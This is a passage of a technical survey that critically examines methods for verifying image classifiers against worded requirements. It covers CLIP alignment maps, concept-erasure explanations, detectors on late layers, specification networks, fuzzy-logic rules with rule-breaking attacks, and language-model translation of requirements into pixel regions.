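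Besides the problem of size, a proof from pixels needs a set of images to start from. If the set is the neighborhood of a photograph that people have labeled a stop sign, the result is ordinary local robustness, which needs no concepts. If the requirement's condition has to pick out the stop signs instead, the verifier must include CLIP's image encoder again, and the result still depends on CLIP agreeing with people.

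The simplest remedy is to run CLIP on every picture and compare its own reading with the classifier's label. This requires neither a box nor a map, and leaves only the fourth premise to assume. Suppose an alarm is raised on RIVAL10 whenever CLIP and the ResNet18 choose different labels. By a rough estimate from the published figures, it would catch the 145 ResNet18 mistakes on photographs that CLIP labels correctly. It would also raise about 42 false alarms, because CLIP is wrong on about 60 test photographs and the ResNet18 is right on all but 18 of them. Nearly four in five alarms would be real, which is far better than the detector built on mapped readings.

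Hu and colleagues reject this option, saying that CLIP is too heavy to run alongside the classifier, but they give no timings. It is also unclear why anyone who can run CLIP would keep a less accurate ResNet18 as the main classifier.

CLIP itself needs protection against attacks. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that one CLIP model's accuracy on general image collections falls from 76.7% to 4.0% when an attacker may change each pixel value by 1/255. R-TPT, one of the defenses the paper compares, raises accuracy under attack to 41.9% for that model and 76.8% for a larger one. It lowers the smaller model's accuracy on clean images by about four points, with no loss for the larger one. These figures come from a ten-step attack, and a longer one might reduce accuracy further. But an attacker would have to fool both the classifier and CLIP with the same image, and make their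 answers agree.

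## Whether the classifier uses a concept or only encodes it

A proof of predict(x, truck) ⇒ wheels > ears shows that "wheels" scores higher than "ears" at every point of the box that the head labels "truck". So the features of trucks encode something about wheels. Mangal and colleagues call such predicates formal explanations of the model's decisions, which suggests that the classifier answers "truck" because of the wheels. But the linear program doesn't test whether the label would change if the information about wheels disappeared.

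### A head that gives the wheels no weight

Suppose the feature vector has two entries between 0 and 1. The entry s is high for boxy shapes, and h is high when wheels are visible. The head outputs "truck" if s is above 0.5 and "dog" otherwise, so h has no effect on the label.

To keep things simple, let the alignment map leave the vector unchanged. Let the direction for "wheels" be (0.8, 0.6), because captions about wheels mostly come with pictures of boxy vehicles, and the direction for "ears" be (−1, 0), because boxy things rarely have ears. The lead of "wheels" over "ears" is then

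(0.8s + 0.6h) − (−s) = 1.8s + 0.6h.

This is above 0.9 wherever the head predicts "truck", so the specification holds by a clear margin on the whole square. But changing h never changes the label. Even a head with random weights satisfies the specification in a box where "wheels" scores highest at every point.

Research on language models met this problem earlier. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't need. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed to test for use by removing the information and measuring the damage. They trained linear classifiers to read grammatical properties from the internal vectors of BERT, a language model that predicts words. Then they removed every direction the classifiers could use and let BERT predict again. As a control, they removed the same number of random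 directions. The figures are percentages:

| Property | Read correctly | Words predicted before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

BERT's vectors encode where phrases start, but its word prediction at that layer doesn't depend on that information, though it does depend on parts of speech. The last row shows why the control matters, since removing 738 random directions does nearly as much damage as removing the 738 it took to erase grammatical relations.

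### Removing concepts from an image's features

Canizales and colleagues test whether image classifiers use chosen concepts. They compute a photograph's feature vector, map it into CLIP space with an affine map, and edit the embedding so that its scores for those concepts are zero. A second affine map takes the edited embedding back to the classifier's feature space, where the head assigns a label. If the label changes, the original label depended on something the edit removed.

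They use this test to define two kinds of explanation for the label of one photograph, relative to a fixed vocabulary of concepts:

- An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that suffices for the label. As long as these concepts stay, the label stays, whichever of the others one erases.
- A contrastive explanation is a set of concepts whose erasure changes the label while all other concepts stay.

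Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside them would work. Suppose a photograph keeps the label "truck" if "wheels" is kept, or if "metallic" and "road" are both kept. The abductive explanations are then {wheels} and {metallic, road}, and the contrastive ones are {wheels, metallic} and {wheels, road}. Every set of one kind shares a concept with every set of the other kind, because changing the label requires removing at least one concept from every sufficient set. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derives this duality for logical explanations in general, and Canizales and colleagues rely on it in one of their search procedures.

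### Three ways to erase

Canizales and colleagues introduce a method called orthogonal erasure. Let C be the matrix whose columns are the concept directions, and let t be a list of target scores, with 0 for each concept to erase and the current score for each concept to keep. The edited embedding is

r = z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − t), where G = CᵀC.

G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, which equals the ordinary inverse if the directions are linearly independent. The bracket contains only the scores to remove, and the rest of the formula converts them into the smallest change to z that removes them without changing the other scores. For a single direction c of length 1, the formula subtracts the projection of z onto c, giving r = z − (c·z)c.

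Whether erasing a concept changes the label can depend on which other scores are kept fixed. In the example with s and h, take a truck at (0.8, 0.7). If "wheels" is the only concept in the vocabulary, erasing it gives (−0.05, 0.06), and the label becomes "dog". If the vocabulary also contains "ears", whose score has to stay at −0.8, erasing "wheels" gives (0.8, −1.07), and the label remains "truck". By this test, the label depends on wheels with the first vocabulary but not with the second, although the head and the photograph are the same. In both cases the edited vector has a negative entry, which no image can produce in this example.

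Erasing one concept while preserving another takes a larger edit when the two are similar. If their directions have a cosine of 0.9, the edit must be 1/√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.3 times as long as one that only erases the first.

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) rebuilds the embedding z from a short list of concept directions. The method chooses directions whose weighted sum, with no negative weights, points in nearly the same direction as z. To erase a concept, one sets its weight to zero and adds up the rest. The rebuilt embedding keeps most of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy but isn't close to the original, so rebuilding changes the vector even when no concept is erased. SpLiCE drew on 15,000 concepts, whereas Canizales and colleagues use at most 300, and the smaller set probably makes the rebuilding rougher.

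The third method, from *LEACE* (2023), uses images labeled for whether the concept is present instead of text. It finds the smallest affine change to the embeddings that gives images with and without the concept the same average embedding. No linear classifier can then predict the concept from those embeddings better than a constant guess. Canizales and colleagues fit it on 500 images, but RIVAL10 has such labels for only 18 attributes, and Canizales and colleagues don't explain where the labels for the rest of their vocabulary come from.

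Erasure has trouble when a concept is correlated with a class, as wheels are with trucks. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that erasing such a concept over a whole population must either destroy the linear signal for the class or leave the concept readable among examples of that class. They found both effects in chest X-rays, where a chest tube often accompanies a collapsed lung. Erasing the tube concept made the diagnosis harder to read, and the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

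If erasing "wheels" changes the label "truck", the edit may have removed part of what makes a truck look like a truck. If the label stays the same, the features may still contain information about wheels. He and colleagues propose a variant that removes only the differences within each class, which recovers most of the lost accuracy for linear readers. For trucks, it would erase only what separates trucks with visible wheels from trucks without them. If the label changed after that edit, that would be much better evidence that the classifier uses wheels.

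### One check in place of 2²⁹⁰

With a vocabulary of 300 concepts and an abductive explanation of ten, the definition requires the label to stay the same under about 2²⁹⁰ combinations of erased and kept concepts. Canizales and colleagues check only the combination in which every concept outside the explanation is erased. This is enough if the head is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never changes the original label.

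A concept that counts against the label can break this assumption. Take a truck with a dog leaning out of the window, and suppose "wheels" adds 3 to the lead of "truck" over "dog", "road" adds 1 and "ears" subtracts 2:

| Concepts kept | Lead of "truck" over "dog" |
| --- | --- |
| None | −0.5 |
| Road | 0.5 |
| Ears | −2.5 |
| Wheels | 2.5 |
| Road, ears | −1.5 |
| Wheels, ears | 0.5 |
| Wheels, road | 3.5 |
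| All three | 1.5 |

The single check accepts {road} as sufficient because the label is "truck" when all other concepts are removed. But {road} is not sufficient, because the label is "dog" if "ears" is also kept. The only sufficient set is {wheels}.

To test the assumption, Canizales and colleagues took the 50 most common explanations for each of ten behaviors, such as "cars labeled correctly" or "lakes labeled pasture". For five photographs per explanation, they restored ten random concepts one at a time and checked the label after each. For abductive explanations, the label held in 52.5% to 99.1% of the checks, with a median of about 74% over the eight behaviors that had enough photographs. They call this the great majority of cases, which is generous for the lower figures. The definition also requires the label to hold for every combination, so one failure disqualifies an explanation.

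The assumption may be unnecessary for orthogonal erasure. The classifiers in the study have linear heads, and the return map is affine. Unless the pipeline rescales the edited embedding, each erased concept j therefore lowers the lead over a given rival class by a fixed amount aⱼ, whatever else one erases, as in the truck example. The worst case for a set X is to erase every concept outside it that supports the label and keep every concept that counts against it. X is sufficient exactly if, for every rival,

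lead before erasure − (sum of the positive aⱼ outside X) > 0.

With ten classes, this takes nine sums. For {road} it gives 1.5 − 3 = −1.5, and for {wheels} it gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, as it should. The paper doesn't use this shortcut, which would make its abductive explanations exact with little extra computation.

For contrastive explanations, the authors prove that the simple check gives the right sets even without monotonicity, and they conclude that violations don't affect the correctness of their algorithms here. But the theorem requires testing every smaller set, while two of their three search procedures shrink a set by trying to drop each concept only once. In the truck example, erasing all three concepts changes the label. Dropping "wheels" from the erased set restores the label "truck", so the procedure keeps "wheels" in the set. It also keeps "road" but drops "ears", and returns {wheels,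 road}, although erasing "wheels" alone already changes the label.

"Formal" therefore means a weaker guarantee here than in the older work on such explanations, where a solver proves that a set of input features fixes the prediction whatever values the others take. A contrastive explanation shows that one edit to one photograph's features changes the label. An abductive one shows that the label survives one such edit, and the rest depends on monotonicity. Neither covers a region of feature space, as the proofs of Mangal and colleagues do. Those proofs don't test whether the label depends on the concept. The erasure test does, but only for one photograph at a time.

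### What the search found

Canizales and colleagues tested zero-shot CLIP with 150 concepts, ResNet18 with 300 and VGG19 with 200. They used RIVAL10 and EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 satellite images in ten classes such as annual crops, pasture and rivers. They analyzed up to 700 images for each behavior. They left out every image whose label stayed the same when they erased the entire vocabulary, because that label depends on something the vocabulary doesn't capture. For CLIP on RIVAL10, each erasure method alone can exclude up to a quarter of the images.

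The search can return thousands of explanations per photograph. The most thorough procedure, using orthogonal erasure, found an average of 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive explanations per photograph for cars that ResNet18 labels correctly, and 10,234 abductive ones for lakes that VGG19 labels "pasture". Some other combinations returned none. The covariance-based method produced almost no abductive explanations because it must refit for each new set of concepts and hit the ten-hour limit. The authors dropped the sparse method for VGG19 because rebuilding the embedding often changed the label.

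For each of the four behaviors in the main text, at least one erasure method needed five or fewer explanations to cover every image that remained in the analysis. To test generalization, the authors randomly split the images of a behavior in half and compared the most frequent explanations in the two halves. The lists mostly agreed, which is unlikely to happen by chance with thousands of candidates. This shows that the results are stable on new images from the same collection, but they would be just as stable if the map or CLIP's readings had a consistent error.

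Many of the common explanations are hard to accept as reasons. In this selection, the sign shows whether the concept's reading is positive or negative:

| Classifier | Images | Explanation | Share of images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | Cars | Keeping "flight" (−) suffices | 88% |
| ResNet18 | Cars | Erasing "civic" (+) changes the label | 88% |
| ResNet18 | Annual crops | Keeping "plate" (+) suffices | 99% |
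| VGG19 | Annual crops | Keeping "modest" (+) suffices | 96% |
| VGG19 | Cats | Keeping "milk" (+) suffices | 57% |

The concept "Honda Civic" makes sense for cars, and "not flight" could separate cars from planes. But "plate" and "modest" don't describe anything visible in a satellite image of a field. The classifier may rely on some property of fields that happens to lie along the directions for these words, in which case the words do not describe that property.

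Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, judged which concepts are relevant to each behavior. Fully plausible explanations outnumbered fully implausible ones, but many mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts. Explanations for CLIP looked the most plausible, and those for VGG19, whose map was poor, looked the least plausible. The authors also interpret pairs such as "rack" (+) with "industrial" (−) for deer as a sign that the method separates two meanings of a word, here antlers and shelving. But among thousands of explanations, some such pairs will appear by chance.

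The erasure methods also give different results for the same cars. Erasing "civic" changes the label for 88% of them with the covariance-based method and 47% with the sparse method. With orthogonal erasure, the most common contrastive explanation contains six concepts and covers 19% of the cars.

Under the covariance-based method, erasing "wheel" (+) and "barrier" (−) together changes the label for 89% of cars. The search tested single concepts before pairs, so erasing "wheel" alone was not enough for those cars.

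### How much "wheels" remains after erasure

The paper also repeats the round-trip check of its maps with an erasure in the middle, and the results show that an erasure may remove little of a concept. For a group of photographs with wheels, erasing "wheels" in CLIP space and mapping back lowered the linear model's score for "wheels" from 0.92 to only 0.79. Erasing "ears" instead lowered it to 0.84. For ResNet18, erasing "horns" lowered the score for horns from 0.77 to 0.42. The paper's criterion only required the score to fall. If a truck keeps its label after such an edit, information about wheels may remain for the head to use.

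When they used the inverse of the original map for the return trip, the score for wheels rose to 10.6 after the erasure. The edited embeddings evidently lie outside the range where the maps are reliable. An abductive check erases far more, nearly the whole vocabulary at once, which is up to 299 directions in a 512-dimensional space. The results for BERT suggest that removing so many directions could change many labels whatever the directions mean. Canizales and colleagues report no control that erases random directions, so it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to the concepts.

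The authors tested whether the explanations predict what happens when the picture itself changes. They used an image-editing model to remove the named concepts from photographs, such as the sea and the freight from pictures of ships. Erasing these concepts from the embedding had changed the label, but 96% of the edited photographs kept their labels, and the removed concepts still had positive readings. The authors infer that encoders fill in concepts from context. Another possible explanation is that the reading for "sea" partly measures how much a picture resembles a ship. Either way, the label depends on the embedding direction named "sea" but not on the water in the picture.

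RIVAL10 would allow a more direct test of the truck requirement, because its annotators outlined each attribute in the photographs. One could cover the wheels of every truck in gray, cover an equal area elsewhere on the truck as a control, and count how many labels change in each case. This test would need neither CLIP nor a map. Covered wheels are unusual too, but the encoder would at least receive an actual picture.

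## Other ways to tie a worded requirement to a check

Because the CLIP approach doesn't require users to label pictures, its readings need a lot of checking afterwards. At least four other methods convert a worded requirement into a check on a network. Each relies on a trained detector, a second network, concepts that people have labeled, or a language model that turns a sentence into a region of a picture. The methods differ in what users have to take on trust, what someone has to label, and which inputs the result covers.

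### A detector trained on a late layer

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a network that Audi developed as a backup for self-driving cars. The network reads a camera image and computes the next point for the car to steer toward. One of the paper's requirements is that the network never suggest steering far left when the road bends right.

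To avoid describing the bend in pixels, people label images as showing a right bend or not, and a small network, the detector, learns to tell them apart from the values in a late layer of the Audi network. The verifier then looks for a list n of late-layer values with

detector(n) = 1 and rest(n) in the forbidden set,

where rest stands for the layers that follow. If there is no such list, the requirement holds. The proof leaves out all the earlier layers, much as Mangal and colleagues did four years later.

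The limits on n again form a minimum-to-maximum box around the training images, here with a monitor at run time. These boxes were often too loose to give useful results, so in some cases Cheng and colleagues also limited the difference between neighboring neurons. For a layer of 512 neurons, this would add 511 differences, far fewer than limiting every pair.

The training images show one stretch of a German highway in different weather and from different lanes. Under these conditions, the solver proved that the network never suggests steering far left in a right bend. It could not prove that the network never suggests going straight there, which would take the car out of its lane. The authors suspect that the network is mainly at fault.

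The proof assumes that if the detector makes no mistakes on the training images, it makes none on any image. This assumption replaces two premises of the CLIP approach, that the map agrees with CLIP and that CLIP agrees with people. For a detector that does make mistakes, let γ be the probability that an image shows a right bend and the detector misses it. The paper then gives the guarantee a probability of 1 − γ, provided that the network behaves safely on the training images the detector misses.

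That figure can look better than it is, because γ is a share of all images, including those of straight roads. If 5% of images show a right bend and the detector misses 40% of them, γ is 2%. The guarantee then has a probability of 98%, although the proof leaves out 40% of the right bends.

Training a detector on labels does at least show when the features lack a concept. The detector for "there is traffic in the next lane" performed barely better than chance. The paper's explanation is that late layers tend to drop information that the output doesn't need. An alignment map can't show that a concept is missing, because it produces a reading for any named concept.

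Like the map, the detector gets its input from the network under test, so it can miss a bend if the earlier layers have lost the information about it.

### A second network inside the specification

The specification networks of Xie and colleagues avoid this weakness because they read the picture themselves. Suppose f is the network that drives the car, and g is a network that people have trained to answer "yes" if a picture contains a stop sign. The requirement then reads

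{x₁ = x₂} y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂) {y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}.

The first pair of braces holds the condition on the inputs, here that both networks get the same picture. The middle part runs the two networks, and the last pair of braces holds the condition on their outputs.

Glare on a stop sign may mislead f while g still answers "yes", and the picture then correctly counts as a counterexample. To keep the two networks from sharing mistakes, the paper recommends training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture. It also suggests that regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply specification networks. A manufacturer could then not choose its own definition of a stop sign.

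The method relies on g being right about stop signs, and people have to label the pictures that g learns from. The proof starts from the pixels and includes both networks in full. Marabou, the underlying verifier, couldn't handle two networks at once, so it had to be extended. According to *The CAISAR Platform*, the competition's standard language couldn't express properties involving two networks either. Roy and colleagues have removed that limitation in version 2.0 of the language.

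Since the verifier has to handle both networks, the experiments used tiny ones. The traffic-sign classifiers took 16-by-16 grayscale pictures (256 inputs) and had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each, while the specification networks had three layers of five. The requirement was that whenever g recognizes a certain sign, f gives the label of that sign. The experiments tested this for ten of the 43 German sign classes, five times each with newly trained networks, and the verifier proved all 50 cases. On handwritten digits, the verifier found counterexamples in every check except one, which ran out of time.

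The 50 proofs are surprisingly strong. The requirement puts no condition on the picture, so it covers every list of 256 numbers, including noise. Two separately trained networks would have to agree on all the noise that g classifies as the sign. A simpler explanation would be that some of the specification networks never output "yes", which would make the requirement vacuously true. The authors attribute the result to the low resolution, but they don't report how accurate the specification networks were or whether they ever output "yes". Running each one on the test signs would settle this.

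Specification networks can also define which inputs a requirement covers. Xie and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures and reconstruct them. It does poorly on pictures unlike its training data, so they apply the requirement only to pictures that it reconstructs to within ε in every pixel. Without this condition, the counterexamples for handwritten digits were often random noise, and the researchers found none that resembled the data. With it, the counterexamples they show look much more like digits.

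This is a more flexible way to describe realistic inputs than a box, though it exempts every picture that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. A small autoencoder for 512-entry feature vectors could play the same role in the CLIP approach. The check would then no longer be a linear program if the autoencoder contained ReLU units, but ten or so of them would be manageable. (The autoencoder in the study had one hidden layer of ten neurons.)

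### Rules over labeled concepts

Both methods so far train one detector for a whole condition such as "contains a stop sign". Another line of work trains detectors for simpler concepts and combines them in rules. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) apply this to networks that find pedestrians in street scenes in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks*. They attach a small linear model to an inner layer and train it on pictures in which annotators have outlined arms, heads and other body parts. For each position in a picture, the model returns a number between 0 and 1 that estimates whether the position belongs to, say, an arm.

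One of their rules is that heads and limbs belong to a person. For every position p, it requires that

IsBodyPart(p) → there is a position q close to p with IsPerson(q).

A pedestrian behind a parked car may have only an arm visible. If the network detects the arm but no person nearby, the rule fails at that position, and the failure shows where the pedestrian was missed. Because the rule refers to positions, it also avoids the binding problem of CLIP's whole-picture readings.

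The authors evaluate such rules in fuzzy logic, where truth values range from 0 to 1. In one version, the truth value of "if a then b" is min(1, 1 − a + b). For the rule "if there is an arm, there is a person", truth values of 0.9 for the arm and 0.2 for the person give 0.3. Raising the person's value to 0.6 gives 0.7. Ordinary logic with a cutoff at 0.5 would call the rule false in the first case and true in the second, and would treat values of 0.6 and 0.95 alike.

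The choice of fuzzy implication matters when both values are small. Another common definition gives 1 if a ≤ b and b otherwise. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.02 the result is 1, but if the values are swapped it is 0.01, even though both may be noise. The paper also calibrates the inputs, so that predictions with a value of 0.9 should be right about nine times in ten. It reports only slight benefits from fuzzy logic and calibration, but finds that a single rule can uncover a substantial share of detection errors.

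The method scores each picture in a test set, or each new picture at run time, so its results hold only for those pictures and aren't a proof, despite the paper's title. Scoring needs no further labels because it compares the network's outputs with each other, but this also means it misses some failures. For example, if the network overlooks both the arm and the person, its outputs still satisfy the rule.

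### Attacks that break a rule

Schwalbe and Raik Dankworth then turned such rules into targets for attacks. Their 2025 position paper sets out the idea, and a longer study in 2026 tests it. An ordinary attack changes the pixels slightly until the label flips. Dankworth and colleagues instead look for small changes that make the network break a rule such as

red ∧ octagonal ⇒ stop sign.

Fuzzy logic turns the rule into a single number, which an ordinary attack algorithm can push down step by step.

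Consider the rule α ⇒ l, where α stands for "red and octagonal" and l for "stop sign". A picture breaks the rule only if α is true and l is false, whereas an ordinary attack needs only l to be false. Every picture that breaks the rule would therefore also count as an ordinary attack. The reverse doesn't hold, because a change that makes the network lose both the red color and the label "stop sign" is an ordinary attack but doesn't break the rule. Adding concepts to α can only shrink the set of violations, and a smaller set may be harder to hit.

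The comparison works differently for a necessary condition such as "if it is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign". A violation is a picture that the network still labels "stop sign" but in which it no longer detects an octagon. An ordinary attack on a stop sign would not count this picture because its label hasn't changed. The theorem compares such rules with attacks that aim for the label "stop sign", and here too the set of violations is no larger than the set of successful attacks. The paper presents exposing such inconsistencies as an advantage of its attacks.

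The experiments covered handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB) with five architectures: LeNet-5, M3, ResNet-8, VGG-16 and a vision transformer. To learn the concepts for traffic signs, Dankworth and colleagues generated 7,227 pictures that combine a shape, a color and a symbol at random, including impossible signs such as a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign. The random combinations prevent a concept classifier from learning octagons in place of the word STOP, or the reverse, because the two always occur together in real pictures.

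Linear classifiers recognized the shapes very well on held-out pictures of this kind. The F1 score combines the share of a concept's pictures that a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct, and 1 is perfect. It was at least 0.988 for octagons and 0.967 for circles in all five architectures. So a classifier trained on suitable labels can make the distinction that the authors doubted CLIP could make. The lettering was much harder to recognize. For the word STOP, the F1 score ranged from 0.196 for the vision transformer to 0.904 for VGG-16. The full rule for stop signs requires the lettering as well as the shape and the color.

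The main experiment retrains each network on an equal mix of clean and attacked pictures. The ordinary attack is projected gradient descent, which can change each pixel value by at most 0.3. If the values run from 0 to 1, this is nearly ten times the limit that Hu and colleagues used on the ResNet18. As a control, a third attack changes pictures to satisfy the rules better.

On clean traffic signs, retraining on rule-breaking pictures matched the F1 scores of ordinary attack training or beat them by up to 2 points. On signs altered by the ordinary attack, it mostly protected the networks less well. The vision transformer scored 0.689, compared with 0.866 after ordinary attack training and zero before any retraining.

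The authors expected a clearer advantage for networks that had learned a shortcut. They made a biased copy of the traffic signs by adding a small colored rectangle to each picture, with a different color for each class, so that a network could read the label off the rectangle. These are the F1 scores for networks trained on the biased copy:

| Architecture | Before retraining | After ordinary attacks | After rule-breaking attacks | After rule-obeying attacks |
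| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

The gain from rule-breaking attacks, which the paper calls significant for the larger models, is at most 2 points, and the scores of individual ResNet-8 runs vary by more than that. The control attack does about as well as the ordinary one, so most of the recovery seems to come from retraining itself. If the clean pictures in the mixture had no rectangles, they alone could explain much of the recovery.

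Dankworth and colleagues also measured how many rules each network satisfies, but they don't use this as their main score. They warn that a rule is always satisfied if its "if" part is never true, so a network that relies on the colored rectangle and detects no octagons or colors satisfies every rule that starts from those concepts. They call for new measures of whether a network reasons correctly.

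The rules in the appendix also have the opposite defect, which the paper doesn't mention. They rule out some correct labels. One rule states that a sign is "no entry" exactly if it is round and white with a red border. Speed limit signs fit this description, so every correctly labeled speed limit sign breaks the rule. For digits, one rule requires an eight to contain a crossing, and another allows crossings only in fours and sevens, so no picture labeled "eight" can satisfy both. Checking whether each label is compatible with all the rules would have caught these contradictions without using a network.

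### Words turned into pixel regions

Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, leave both the network and the verifier as they are and automate the translation between them. One of their examples is that a bird classifier should still be correct if something covers the bird's beak. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model reads the sentence and extracts an object ("bird beak") and an operation ("occlude").
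2. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a description in free text, draws a box around the beak in a given picture x.
3. The user looks at the box and approves or rejects it. If the user rejects it, the procedure stops and returns "unknown".
4. A program writes the condition for an ordinary verifier: N(x′) = N(x) for every picture x′ that results from covering the box in x, where N is the classifier.

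In the first step, two language models, GPT 5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, identified the right object or operation in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, the prompt and the dataset. Finding the region was much harder. On pictures of 200 bird species, the four settings tested found the right region 23%, 38%, 55% and 55% of the time. At least one of the four succeeded in 83% of cases, but to get close to that figure in practice, someone would have to pick the right box from several candidates.

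With the best setting, 45% of the boxes are wrong, so the approval step is essential. If a user approves a box around a branch, the verifier may return a valid proof about the branch. But the mapping was right every time for a table of credit applicants, where a word like "age" corresponds to a column.

The translation also loses something, because the condition requires the label to stay the same even when it is wrong. The bird classifier mislabels about 25% of pictures, and for those a proof would guarantee that it keeps its wrong label when the beak disappears. Elboher and colleagues show one query that ended in a counterexample, but they don't report how many queries the verifier could settle.

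The beak is in a different place in each picture, so the condition has to be written separately for each one. A proof covers only changes to the beak region of that picture, and each new picture needs a new box, a new approval and a new proof. The method is a form of local robustness in which the words determine which pixels may change.

For the same reason, the method can't state the stop-sign requirement, which concerns all pictures that show a stop sign. The language model can choose among nine operations, such as removing, rotating or adding noise to an object, and all of them modify an existing picture. The closest requirement the method can state is that a particular photograph of a stop sign keeps its label when, for example, noise is added to the trees behind the sign. Grounding DINO could select photographs with stop signs, but it isn't part of the proof, so the result wouldn't extend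 to any other photograph.

### Trust, labels and coverage

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that large pretrained models should help write specifications but should not act as trusted oracles, and that their outputs should be checked independently wherever correctness can be specified formally. The method with pixel regions follows this advice, since the user does the checking. In the CLIP approach, the pretrained model defines the concept inside the requirement, and there is no formal statement of "shows wheels" to check it against. A specification network also defines the concept, but its builder at least chooses the pictures that determine the definition.

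The approaches can also be combined. A linear concept classifier would fit into the linear program of Mangal and colleagues unchanged, because it divides the feature space into two halves, just as a strength predicate does. The classifier has its own threshold, so "octagonal" would no longer need a list of rival concepts. The requirement could then be that a sign with a red color, an octagonal shape and the word STOP never gets the label "speed limit". With a single-layer head and one speed limit label, one linear program would check this over a box.

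For a requirement that someone knows in advance, such as one about road signs, the labels seem worth collecting. CLIP is more useful for trying out many concepts quickly.

| Approach | Taken on trust | What people label | Inputs the result covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP directions with an alignment map | CLIP's readings and the map | Nothing to create a concept, but marked photographs to check it | All feature vectors in a box |
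| Detector on a late layer | The detector is right on every image | Images with and without the property | All late-layer values within the limits seen in training |
| Specification network | The second network is right | Pictures with and without the object | All pixel values, or those an autoencoder reconstructs well, for very small networks |
| Rules over labeled concepts | The concept classifiers and the rules | Pictures or outlines for each concept | The tested pictures, plus any violations that an attack finds near them |
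| Words turned into pixel regions | The language model and the object finder, subject to the user's approval | Nothing, but the user approves a region in each picture | Changes to one region of one picture |
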